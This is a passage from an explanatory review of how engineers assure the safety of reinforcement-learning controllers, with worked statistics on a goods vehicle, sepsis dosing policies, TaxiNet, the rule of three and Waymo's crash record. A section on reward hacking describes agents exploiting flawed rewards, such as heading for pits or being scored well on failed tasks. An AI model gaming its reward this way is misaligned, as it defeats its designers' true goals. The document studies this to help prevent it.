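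6. Deployment. Engineers check the component on its real hardware and plan how to monitor it. The stop-sign network might run in the car on a lighter software library that stores its weights less precisely, in which case they repeat the verification there. AMLAS-RL adds that the log of failures should cover sequences of states, because a single bad action seldom explains a crash.

If the component fails at any stage, the engineers return to an earlier one.

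In AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the system. If they could, they might tune the policy to those particular tests, even unintentionally, and passing them would be weaker evidence of safety. Paterson and colleagues ask for balanced development data, but they want verification data to over-represent realistic hard cases and to come from people with an adversarial mindset. The separate team helped in the goods vehicle example, where the developers placed the vehicle, the goal and the obstacle at random in all 1,000 trials, and only the verification team thought to start the vehicle beside the obstacle.

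Using separate teams does not protect against errors in a tool they share. In this example, both teams tested the vehicle in the same simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, and the example assumes that it models the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. A real simulator would have errors that would affect both teams' results in the same way. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

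AMLAS covers the six premises unevenly. It addresses the model, implementation and persistence premises with explicit claims that the formal model adequately represents the network and its environment, that differences in deployed hardware or software do no damage, and that someone will manage any deployment assumption that fails in service. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the wider safety process must justify. None of its patterns has a separate claim about statistical uncertainty or operator behaviour, although engineers can include human variation in the robustness requirements. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the whole system.

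### An audit of the goods vehicle

The published results for the vehicle are:

| | Required | Developers' trials (1,000) | Random verification trials (500) | Trials near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

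The vehicle passes on the model-checking figures but fails near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage to revise the training and test plans. The process worked here, because it stopped a vehicle that would have passed on three of the four columns.

Sampling error also weakens the evidence in those three columns. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a standard error of √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. The 500 random verification trials give an interval of about 57% to 65%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% could plausibly have produced either result, so neither shows that the rate is at least 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because the interval for the success rate there is about 51% to 64%.

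The model-checking result probably isn't further, independent confirmation, because the verification team ran 5,000 trials and estimated the Markov chain's transition probabilities from them. Each state of the chain records the stage of the journey, the energy left, and the distances to the obstacle and to unsafe zones. The energy falls by one at every step whatever the vehicle does, so it also serves as a clock.

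If the transition probabilities are raw fractions and the chain's state includes a clock, the chain reproduces the share of trials in each state at every step. Its probability for each state at the first step is the share of trials that started there. Multiplying those shares by the counted fractions of moves gives exactly the share of trials in each state at the second step, and the same calculation works for every later step. The 60.4% would then just be the proportion of the 5,000 trials that reached the goal, provided that the team recorded energy step by step and did not group it into bands.

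Read that way, the figure has a 95% interval of 59.0% to 61.8%, which still includes values below the 60% requirement. If the true rate is 60.4%, raising the lower end of the interval to 60% would take about 57,000 trials. That many trials is feasible in a simulator, but on a real vehicle it would be cheaper to train a policy that clears the requirement by a wider margin.

The collision requirement has better support. The intervals for both sets of random trials lie below 10%, the higher one ending at about 9%. Near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 trials give an interval of roughly 5% to 12%, so the evidence there is inconclusive. Neither requirement covers missions that run out of energy. A mission can end only at the goal, at the obstacle or with no energy left, so the model-checking figures imply that about 34% of missions end with a stranded vehicle. The requirements allow this because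 the operator can recover an undamaged vehicle, though a customer waiting for the goods might want different requirements.

The requirement is that the vehicle will not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests measured the average over many missions. The average of 15.94 over random starts is possible if no mission exceeds 20 steps, but also if the vehicle spends 21 steps in unsafe zones in about three quarters of missions and none in the rest. The trials near the obstacle averaged 23.48 steps, so at least some of them exceeded 20. Random placement allows those starting positions too, so the vehicle violates the requirement as written, even though its average over random starts is below the limit.

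The verification team could check the actual requirement by adding a counter of unsafe steps to the state and computing P=?[F unsafe_steps>20], the probability that a mission exceeds the limit. Someone would then have to decide what probability is acceptable, since "will not" permits only a probability of zero.

The printed formulas also contain an error. In the definition of a state, the variable m is 2 when the vehicle has hit the obstacle and 3 when it has reached the goal, but the formal properties swap these values. They require m=2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and m=3 with a probability of at most 0.1, which would mean that the vehicle hits the obstacle in most missions and rarely reaches the goal. The published percentages make sense only with the intended meaning, so the team probably ran the right queries and the error is only in the text.

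The reward formula has a similar problem. It subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. Training on that formula would encourage collisions, but this vehicle hits the obstacle in fewer than 8% of missions, which again suggests a printing error. The 7.56% collision rate can't be exact either, since it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

A reviewer can find such mistakes by comparing the definitions, but a model checker can't, because it computes the answer to a wrong query just as it would for a right one. The team can also quickly test for swapped labels by running the queries on two tiny hand-made chains, one that always reaches the goal and one that always hits the obstacle, and checking whether the right one passes.

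## Does the checked requirement capture the harm?

The labels in the goods vehicle's formulas were swapped, so anyone who ran them as printed would have checked the wrong property. A correctly printed formula can also fail to capture the harm, because it comes at the end of several translations. Somebody first describes a hazard, a situation that can lead to harm. Engineers derive a safety requirement from it, developers write a reward function to train the policy, and analysts check a property precise enough for a computer to evaluate.

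All four differ in a project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) studied a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

- Hazard: a patient's vasopressor dose changes suddenly. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.
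- Safety requirement: sudden changes in the recommended dose must be "close to clinician practice".
- Reward function: +15 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −15 otherwise, with intermediate rewards based on organ failure and blood lactate.
- Checked property: the dose never changes by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next.

The requirement covers only the recommendation, but a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation can also change the dose that reaches the patient. The reward does not account for changes in dose. The policy chooses among five dose levels with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. The check counts a jump from 0 to 0.786 as sudden but passes a jump from 0.04 to 0.786, even though that is a change of 0.746.

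Of 2,160 test patients, 3% had at least one sudden change under their actual clinicians, compared with 35% under the policy trained on this reward. Jia and colleagues then added the latest change in dose to the policy's inputs and a penalty for large jumps to the training objective. The share fell to 8%, and they consider the requirement met. But 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and nobody had defined "close", so the requirement had no threshold for failure.

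### Whether people can read the formal property

A clinician or operator who understands the hazard could in principle read the formal property and object to it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can judge what a formal specification guarantees. They gave 62 people the rules of a capture-the-flag game and a series of specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals to operators like F and G. For each specification, participants judged whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

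Participants did worst on specifications that allowed a loss, and overlooking a possible loss is the mistake that matters most for safety. Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that even students and researchers who knew temporal logic sometimes left out F or G, or added one by accident. Such mistakes could turn G(distance ≥ 0.25), which requires a drone to keep its distance throughout a flight, into F(distance ≥ 0.25), which requires it to do so only once. Almost any flight would satisfy the second formula, so the calculated probability of success would be misleadingly high.

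### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, as with the vehicle that always drives in reverse, comes from a gap between the requirement and the reward. Let J(π) measure how well a policy π does what its designers want, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected return under the reward they wrote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if there are two policies with Ĵ(π₂) > Ĵ(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁), so that optimising the reward can make the true outcome worse. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

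*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) trains an agent on a small grid containing pits it should avoid. The designers changed the reward for falling into a pit to +20, above the threshold of 7.774 at which falling in becomes worthwhile. The best policy under the new reward heads for the nearest pit, and the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten training runs. The designers had earlier mistaken a different case for reward hacking, where the agent behaved badly even though the written reward favoured other behaviour. To tell the two cases apart, they had to compute the best policy for the written reward and compare it with the learned one. The distinction matters because rewriting the reward won't fix a failure of the learning algorithm.

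On larger problems nobody can compute the best policy, but engineers can still check how much risk a reward allows. Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a trip, loses 100 for crashing, and gets nothing for staying parked. If p is the probability of a crash, driving has a higher expected score than parking when 10(1 − p) − 100p > 0, or p < 1/11, so driving scores higher on average even if the car crashes on one trip in twelve.

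*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) did this calculation for published reward functions. Even the most risk-averse one tested would favour letting a car drive if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers. The paper also found that at least 13 of 19 publications rewarded how the car drove, not just the outcome. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

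According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main automotive safety standards don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. The simplest substitute, a fixed penalty for each collision, gives a near miss the same score as passing at a safe distance. Generating reward functions automatically doesn't remove the problem either. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined two programs that do this for robot hands, and found that 10.4% of one program's rewards and 4.7% of the other's gave high scores on tasks the robot had failed.

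*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking caused by a flawed reward from reward hacking caused by a flawed training environment, in which an agent exploits a bug or an omission in the simulator. The remedy for the second kind is usually to fix the environment.

### Finding the hazards

One method of hazard analysis, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. Analysts ask how each flow through a plant could deviate from what the designers intended. Jia and colleagues used SHARD, a variant for computer systems that applies the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect to flows of information.

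Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the vasopressor workflow and found six hazards. For one of these, a sudden change of dose, they listed 19 possible causes, including a pump failure, a coarse reward function and a doctor's uncritical acceptance of the computer's advice. They left out the guideword "early" because clinicians are still investigating whether vasopressors should start sooner. A team can't use a guideword to decide what counts as a deviation when the right treatment isn't yet known.

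Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a hazard analysis technique that considers more causes of accidents than component failure. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong context, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too short or too long a time. They then look for what could cause each hazardous case and write requirements to prevent it.

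This works badly for a network that converts sensor readings directly into motor commands, because the diagram has no separate "avoid the obstacle" action to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into subtasks and test the trained policy on each one, varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays to find unsafe actions. They then restrict the conditions of use or change the training, and repeat the analysis until the policy meets the safety criteria.

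The test case is a simulated drone that delivers a parcel in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and coming closer is one of the listed hazards. The subtasks are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, the drone starts a fixed distance in front of a tree and must reach a point the same distance behind it. It succeeded in all 20 flights in still air. The success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%.

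"Success" here is a weaker standard than the requirement. Even in still air with a single tree, the drone avoided crashing but came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. Earlier slides on the same project, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), show the drone keeping that distance in the same condition, so the two accounts conflict.

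Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. Twenty flights can't support that conclusion, because even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The search was still useful, because it exposed the policy's weakness in wind. According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

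Analysts must choose the subtasks by hand, a limitation Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge. In the drone study, the subtasks were derived from successful missions. An aborted landing or a recovery from a violent gust occurs mostly in missions that go wrong, so it may never become a subtask. Starting every test at a fixed distance from the tree also leaves out the awkward positions and speeds the drone might have when the navigation phase ends. The method does not guarantee that analysts find every hazard.

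### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped similar patient conditions into 750 states. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that an algorithm then computed which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses would most reduce deaths in each state.

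The Artificial Intelligence Clinician for sepsis was rewarded for patient survival at 90 days. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains that a healthy blood pressure wasn't rewarded instead because the best target is uncertain, and because treatments that improve such short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

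A reward based only on survival doesn't rule out any particular dose. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that a safety analysis of the AI Clinician found no hard-coded rule against obviously dangerous decisions. To address this, Festor, Jia and colleagues followed parts of the AMLAS method in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Clinical experts defined four hazardous scenarios, two of underdosing and two of overdosing, and the team looked for them at 984,269 decision points in the patient records.

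| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
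| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries. Venous pressure is measured in the large veins near the heart and is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions in total. (The table's rows add up to exactly 1,000 more, presumably because some decisions fit two scenarios.) At the same decision points, the original policy recommended 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians made but only 6% fewer than the original policy recommended.

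A penalty lowers the score of an unsafe choice but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that in one state, withholding treatment has an estimated return of 80 and the best alternative has 45. After a 30-point penalty, withholding treatment still scores higher, at 50. Grouping patients into states may weaken the penalty further. If the retrained policy uses the same kind of broad states, and only a fifth of the patients in one of them have very low blood pressure, the average penalty for withholding treatment there is 6 points instead of 30.

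The hazard that prompted the work therefore remains, because the retrained policy still has no rule that forbids these decisions. Removing the flagged doses from the available actions would forbid them. Yan and Shen (2025) choose an option between these two for their own sepsis policy. They limit a separate safety cost, so that a higher reward can't compensate for exceeding the limit.

The counts also come from patients treated by human clinicians. If a hospital followed the policy, the policy's doses would change the patients' later condition, and the four scenarios might arise more or less often. The 18,929 figure is therefore a count of bad advice on past cases and can't be converted into a rate of unsafe decisions in use.

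### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Researchers use it in medicine because they can't try an unproven policy on patients just to see what happens. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight

w = ∏ₜ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where πₑ is the policy under evaluation, π_b is the clinicians' policy, and the product runs over all the decisions in the patient's stay. The estimated value is the average of w times the patient's return. Patients whose actual treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended count for more.

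If the new policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as a clinician gives a different dose. If clinicians chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 (2¹³) would match the policy over 13 decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that a learned sepsis policy had on average only 25 usable patients out of 3,855. Their stays were also shorter, at 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with an average of 13.

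In the same study, one estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had given them neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this bias can't explain the AI Clinician's high score, because it recommends more vasopressor on average than clinicians do. Their reply answers the charge that the policy scores well by withholding treatment, but doesn't address how few patients such estimates rest on. Komorowski and colleagues accept that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, not a device ready for use.

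Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. The two policies were scored with different rewards, so the fall from 99.5 to 90 doesn't necessarily mean that more patients would die under the retrained policy. If survival is worth 100 points, a patient who survives after one flagged decision scores 100 under the old reward and 70 under the new one. Festor and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a lower value.

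For the same reason, these values can't show that the retraining left survival unharmed. To find out, the team would have to score both policies on survival alone and explain the scale. If death counts as −100 and survival as +100, as in Gottesman and colleagues' study, a mortality rate m gives a value of 100 − 200m before discounting. A value of 99.5 would then mean that 0.25% of patients die, and the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half do. The actual mortality in the AI Clinician's data was about 22%. Either the 2022 values are on some other scale or the estimates are badly wrong, and readers can't convert them into survival rates in either case.

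### Disputed thresholds and missing context

Doctors disagree about when blood pressure is too low or too high, so the four scenarios could seem arbitrary. Festor and colleagues reply that expert clinicians refined them over several rounds and deliberately chose extremes that are "obviously" dangerous. They also repeated the comparison between clinicians and the original policy over a range of blood-pressure thresholds. The policy made significantly fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in every scenario except C, where the difference was not significant. This is a good answer to doubts about the exact cut-offs, at least for that comparison.

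The records also omit much of what a doctor sees at the bedside, and this objection is harder to answer. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) gives the example of fluid losses that no electronic record captures. The AI Clinician could recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor can see already has too much. Missing context can also make a sound decision look hazardous. For instance, some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high blood pressure.

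Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but they concede that some dying patients probably remained in the data. These patients would inflate the clinicians' count of hazardous decisions and also distort what the policy learned. They also found that clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps deliberately and with good reason. Scenario A accounts for most of the clinicians' hazardous decisions, so the claim that the retrained policy is 12% safer than the clinicians is doubtful. The 6% improvement over the original policy is a fairer comparison, since neither policy had the information available at the bedside.

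Festor and colleagues also say that a finished system would need to cover more hazards, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. Sudden dose changes are another hazard that none of the four scenarios covers. Habli and colleagues had warned that the AI Clinician might recommend such changes because it ignores the patient's earlier states. A version that avoided all four scenarios could still take a patient with normal blood pressure from no vasopressor to the maximum dose in a single step.

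## Does the model match the conditions of use?

Even when a requirement captures the harm exactly, analysts still check it against a model. Two of the six premises are that this model represents the conditions of use and that its probabilities are close to the real ones. TaxiNet, Boeing's network for guiding an aeroplane along a taxiway, is a good test of both because its model is mostly a table counting the network's mistakes.

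### TaxiNet in bright and dark images

The table Păsăreanu and colleagues used mixes images taken in different light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Christopher Watson and colleagues sorted the images into bright and dark and counted the mistakes in each group. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. Overall accuracy was about 70%, which implies roughly 57% of the images were dark.

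The kind of mistake also depends on the light. When the aeroplane was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for left in 44. In dark images, it got both right 499 times and mistook the heading for left 621 times. The controller steers right when the heading appears to be left, so in each of those 621 cases it would have steered a correctly placed aeroplane off course.

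Watson and colleagues then modelled 20-step stretches in constant light and joined them in pairs. An error again means exceeding the limit on either position or heading. In the nominal start, the aeroplane is centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the figures below assume the worst case for the remaining probability of up to 0.1.

| Light in the two stretches | Nominal start | Start probably near the centre | Start probably far right |
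|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled row uses a single table of mistakes for all the images. In the resulting Markov chain, the light is random at every step and dark about 57% of the time, which does not happen when a real aeroplane taxis. The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the true figure for a bright run and little more than half the true figure for a dark one.

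It also depends on how many dark photographs happened to be in Boeing's data, so it isn't a meaningful average. At an airport where 95% of runs are entirely in bright light and the rest entirely in the dark, the average would be at most 0.95 × 0.030 + 0.05 × 0.551, or about 0.056.

Shuffling bright and dark pictures also hides the danger of a long dark stretch. The pooled chain has slightly more darkness than a run that is half bright and half dark, yet its error probability is lower, presumably because a bright picture soon follows a dark one and gives the aeroplane a chance to recover.

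### What separate scenarios add, and what they assume

The scenario method can also handle light that changes in an unknown order. For each stretch, it computes the probability of an error from every starting state and where the aeroplane is likely to be if there is no error. Multiplying these summaries gives the result for any sequence.

Suppose that an aeroplane which meets a certain condition on its position at the start of any stretch has an error probability of at most ε over that stretch and, if it makes no error, meets the condition again at the end. Then the error probability over k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01, so the error probability over five stretches is at most 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark they used ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% over five stretches. That bound is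 too high to justify operating an aeroplane, but an engineer can use the contrast to decide where to retrain the network, or whether to exclude darkness from the operational design domain.

Excluding darkness requires a definition of "dark" and a way of detecting it. The method assumes that an expert can list the relevant conditions and supply representative images of each. Within a condition, it assumes that TaxiNet's errors depend only on the aeroplane's rough position and heading, and it still treats successive images as independent. It models the light as switching abruptly between bright and dark, with no dusk. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work and say that their error probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt", because the models are high-level abstractions.

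### Distribution shift and simulation error

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in service and those in its training or test data. If only the mix of known conditions changes, an analyst with separate figures for each condition can reweight them, as in the 95% example. But if snow covers the taxiway and the data contain no snow, reweighting can't account for it because the analyst has no figure for snow.

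A controller's own mistakes can also cause a shift, by taking it into situations that were rare in training. TaxiNet estimated the position correctly in 84% of images taken on the centre line, but in only 36% of those taken far to the right and 25% of those taken far to the left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the training runs followed the centre line.

Another problem with simulated data is that the simulator can be wrong about friction, sensor noise or how other people behave. Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated race car that steers by laser range readings. From a nominal start, its worst-case error probability was 0.338 over four left turns and 0.069 over four right turns. They trained the car's network on simulated readings and measured its mistakes on a separate set generated in the same way. This test can show whether the network has memorised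 its training data, but not whether real laser readings differ from simulated ones.

Engineers have to compare the simulator with physical tests to find out whether it matches the conditions of use. They record a real run, reproduce its starting conditions and commands in the simulator, and compare the trajectories and sensor outputs. They should then compare the simulated and real values of the quantity the safety claim uses, such as the failure rate, on runs they did not use to tune the simulator. A simulator can reproduce ordinary trajectories to the centimetre and still get the failure rate wrong, because failures tend to happen at the limits of grip or visibility, where the physics is hardest to model.

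In 2018, OpenAI measured the gap between simulated and real performance for a robot hand that turned a block to one target orientation after another. OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, using many randomly varied versions of the simulator so that the policy wouldn't depend on the details of any one of them. Each run ended at the first failure or after 50 successes. The median was 50 successes in simulation but 13 on the physical hand. Without the random variation in training, the median on the physical hand was zero. Randomising a simulator can make a policy more robust, but the simulated results were still a poor estimate of performance on the physical hand.

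### The rule of three

The second premise, that the estimates are accurate, can fail even if the data come from exactly the conditions of use, because the sample is finite. The problem is most obvious for events that never occurred in the sample.

Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

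(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound p on the failure probability is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

TaxiNet's data include 629 images taken from far to the right of the centre line. The network did not place the aeroplane on the left in any of them. The chain therefore assigns this mistake a probability of zero, but the 95% upper confidence bound, by the rule of three, is 3/629, or about 0.5%.

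If the aeroplane is far to the right and heading straight, estimating its position as "left" nearly always makes the controller steer right, which takes the aeroplane off the taxiway. But more common mistakes add much more risk here. TaxiNet places such an aeroplane on the centre line with probability 0.240 and estimates its heading as left with probability 0.304. Together, these errors also make the controller steer right, so the chain already has a 7.3% chance of leaving the taxiway at that step. The unseen mistake could add at most half a percentage point. The zeros would matter far more in a better network, whose remaining risk might come mostly from mistakes not yet observed.

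Splitting the data by condition loosens these bounds. If the 629 images divide between bright and dark in the same proportion as the whole set, about 270 of them are bright, and the bound for bright light rises to 1.1%. A more realistic model, with separate tables for rain, dusk and glare, would have even fewer images per table. The bounds also require independent trials. If some of the images were successive frames from one video, they would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images.

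### One failure in a billion hours

For the most dangerous failures of an aircraft system, engineers commonly aim for a rate of no more than one in a billion flight hours. The chance of T hours without a failure at rate λ is e^(−λT), so after T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Showing a rate of one in a billion by testing would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. If the developers changed the software during the test, strictly speaking they would have to start again.

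Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this would mean extrapolating far beyond the data. The other is to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will rarely fail together. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as measuring their combined reliability directly. Two networks trained on the same images may also fail on the same inputs, and showing that they fail independently would be just as hard.

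In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a prior (a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate) and updates it on the evidence. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

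After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without failure, and about one chance in 1,000 of doing so for the next million. On this view, a failure-free record is good evidence only about a future period of roughly the same length or shorter.

But engineers may know more than this before testing begins, because they have a simple design, a proof of part of the code, or years of experience with a similar product. Later work on conservative Bayesian inference, some of it by Littlewood and Strigini themselves, uses such evidence without requiring a complete prior.

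Suppose that the earlier evidence justifies a probability c that the system is free of a certain fault, with nothing known about the failure rate if the fault is present. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would pass n trials. After n clean trials, the probability of passing n more is at least

[c + (1 − c)x²] / [c + (1 − c)x],

where x takes whatever value makes the result lowest. With c = 0.9, the lowest value is 97.4%, at x ≈ 0.49. That is much better than an even chance. However long the system runs afterwards, the probability of no failure from this fault never falls below 90%.

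This answer is mathematically sound, but the analyst has to justify c with evidence from outside the tests, or the same evidence would be counted twice. The trials have to be representative of service, the system has to stay the same, and someone has to notice every failure. Littlewood and Strigini's original doubt also remains. An analyst who concludes from a few thousand hours of testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours must have been nearly convinced of it beforehand, and it's hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence for complex software.

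This argument is even harder to make for a learned controller. A short program with a proof can plausibly have a high probability of being free of faults, but TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in about 30% of images, so c is zero for the network as a whole. An engineer could still make the argument for one particular mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using formal analysis of the network to prove that some of the unseen transitions can't occur. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the images it covers, and nobody can write one for every picture a camera might take from the far right of a taxiway.

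### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's driverless taxis have an unusually large public record against which to test these arguments. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected of human drivers. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

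The human crash rate could be biased because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the human rate falls to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and that comparison uses no correction. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The analysis found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The difference in all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

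The evidence for a large reduction in injury crashes is therefore strong, but the reduction is relative to the average human driver, and that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the reduction mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. The figures for different types of crash only partly fit that explanation. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where braking systems have so far helped little, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its total.

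Waymo has much less data on the worst outcomes. Its 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. Because a count of three could be low by chance, the true reduction could be as low as about 85%, which is still large. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to assess deaths alone. Even with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 3/271.3 million, or 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the death rate on American roads. There has also been a fatal crash involving a Waymo car. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him.

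Waymo partly fills this gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is relevant evidence about rare events, but it depends on how well the simulation reproduces the other driver and the car's own sensors.

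The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group to draw conclusions from. Applying the pooled rate to next month's version assumes that it is no worse than the older ones.

### Freeway construction zones

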